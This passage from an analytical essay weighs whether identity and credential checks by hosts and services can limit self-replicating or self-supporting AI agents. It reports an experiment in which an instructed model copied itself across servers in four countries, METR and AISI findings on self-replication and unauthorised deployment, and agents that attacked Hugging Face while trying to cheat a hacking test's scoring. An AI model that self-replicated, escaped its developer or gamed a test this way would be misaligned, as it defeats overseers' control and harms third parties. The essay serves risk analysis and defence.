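In another test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy moved on to Finland, and the next reached India. No copy had to open an account or pay for a server, so a host's identity check would not have applied to any of the three moves.

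This falls well short of an agent surviving on the open internet. The researchers had prepared the machines and told the agents where to find them. Real servers usually have more defences, and only a small share of those that strangers can reach have chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle. Speed would help an agent that found them, though, because each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make and organisations typically take ten days to notice an intruder.

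The agents in the experiment were also following instructions, so it measured ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues cite tests by the British AI Security Institute in which success at skills needed for self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously. A METR assessment covered the most capable internal models at four leading AI companies in early 2026. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

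The closest real event is the break-in at Hugging Face, though it involved hosted agents that depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, rather than self-run ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They were trying to find out how a hacking test was automatically scored so that they could cheat on it, and the investigation does not describe them as seeking money or trying to survive. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task it was given. The incident is evidence that agents can attack a third party without anyone intending it, but not that they can support themselves afterwards.

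### Whether greater capability weakens the checks

A more capable agent has to deal with fewer gatekeepers for a given task. It can break into a computer instead of renting one, and it may be better at passing for a person. As small models improve, it also needs less hardware.

More ambitious aims would increase that number. Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, labour, money, energy and physical infrastructure. It might steal some computing power, but it would need suppliers and workers for much of the rest. If each of *k* services independently stops a share *p* of attempts, then

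**share stopped by at least one service = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each service has a 20% chance of stopping an attempt (*p*), five services together stop 67% of attempts. These figures are illustrative and assume that getting past one service doesn't help with the next. If all five accept the same stolen identity, the combined figure could stay close to 20%. If break-ins replace three of the five purchases, *k* falls to two and the checks stop 36%.

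The checks are therefore likely to weaken first against short attacks, which need few suppliers and which agents are already learning to carry out. An agent that tried to grow for months would face many more checks and give people more time to notice it. But experiments so far provide little evidence about such long efforts, because none has required an agent to find its own targets, fund itself and withstand active opposition.

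### The dispute over partial coverage

Qu and colleagues argue that central control by hosts, platforms or governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-supporting agents. Defenders of credential checks can accept this, since most measures against crime make it rarer without ending it. Suppose, for illustration, that a credential costs an offender $50 and services bar it after 20 attempts, which adds $2.50 to the cost of each attempt. A mass scam that earns $1 per attempt is then no longer worthwhile, while a fraud that earns $500 per attempt is hardly affected.

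Credentials could also limit how many agents one person runs. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each. If those were all the owners, a limit of ten agents per person would have left at most 170,000 agents. Such a limit would make it harder for one person to fake a crowd, for instance by having many agents praise the same seller.

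Another argument for partial coverage is that an attack usually has several stages, so defenders don't have to block all of them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives the example of an attack on the Firefox browser that Epoch AI built with the open-weight model GLM-5.3. It could take files from a user's computer, but only if the user visited a website the attacker had prepared. So besides the flaw in Firefox, the attacker would need a web address and a host, or someone else's site.

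Lambert uses the example to argue that finding a flaw is different from causing harm. He is not using it to defend credential checks. He had written that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Then, in October 2026, a wave of serious software flaws came to light, along with more reported hacks. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

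Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* counters that "raising the cost" is no longer a viable way to defend a system, because failure no longer constrains attackers who have agents. Part of the worry is that agents can keep trying. If a check stops 90% of attempts and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. This is nearly true when an agent is looking for a badly protected server, but much less so if the offender loses a bank account or a verified identity with each failure. Red Sky Alliance's argument is therefore strong for break-ins, which credential checks mostly miss, and weaker for services that can bar a person by name.

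Critics also object that the checks fall mostly on harmless people, since every lawful owner has to get a credential or accept refusals. The offenders whom checks stop most reliably may also do the least damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 petty fraudsters would each cause $1,000 in losses and 20 organised groups would each cause $100,000. If checks stop half of the fraudsters and one of the groups, they stop 41 of the 100 offenders but prevent only about 7% of the losses.

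Defenders can reduce that burden by checking agents only at the steps where checks help most, as Chan and colleagues advised for IDs. A shop that lets any agent read its prices but asks for proof before opening a merchant account would place little burden on the traveller looking for a flight to Lisbon. It would be harder to justify refusing the traveller's agent at every website because some other agent might be dangerous. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents. Refusing every agent without credentials could therefore keep out a harmless hobbyist and admit an offender who uses such a platform.
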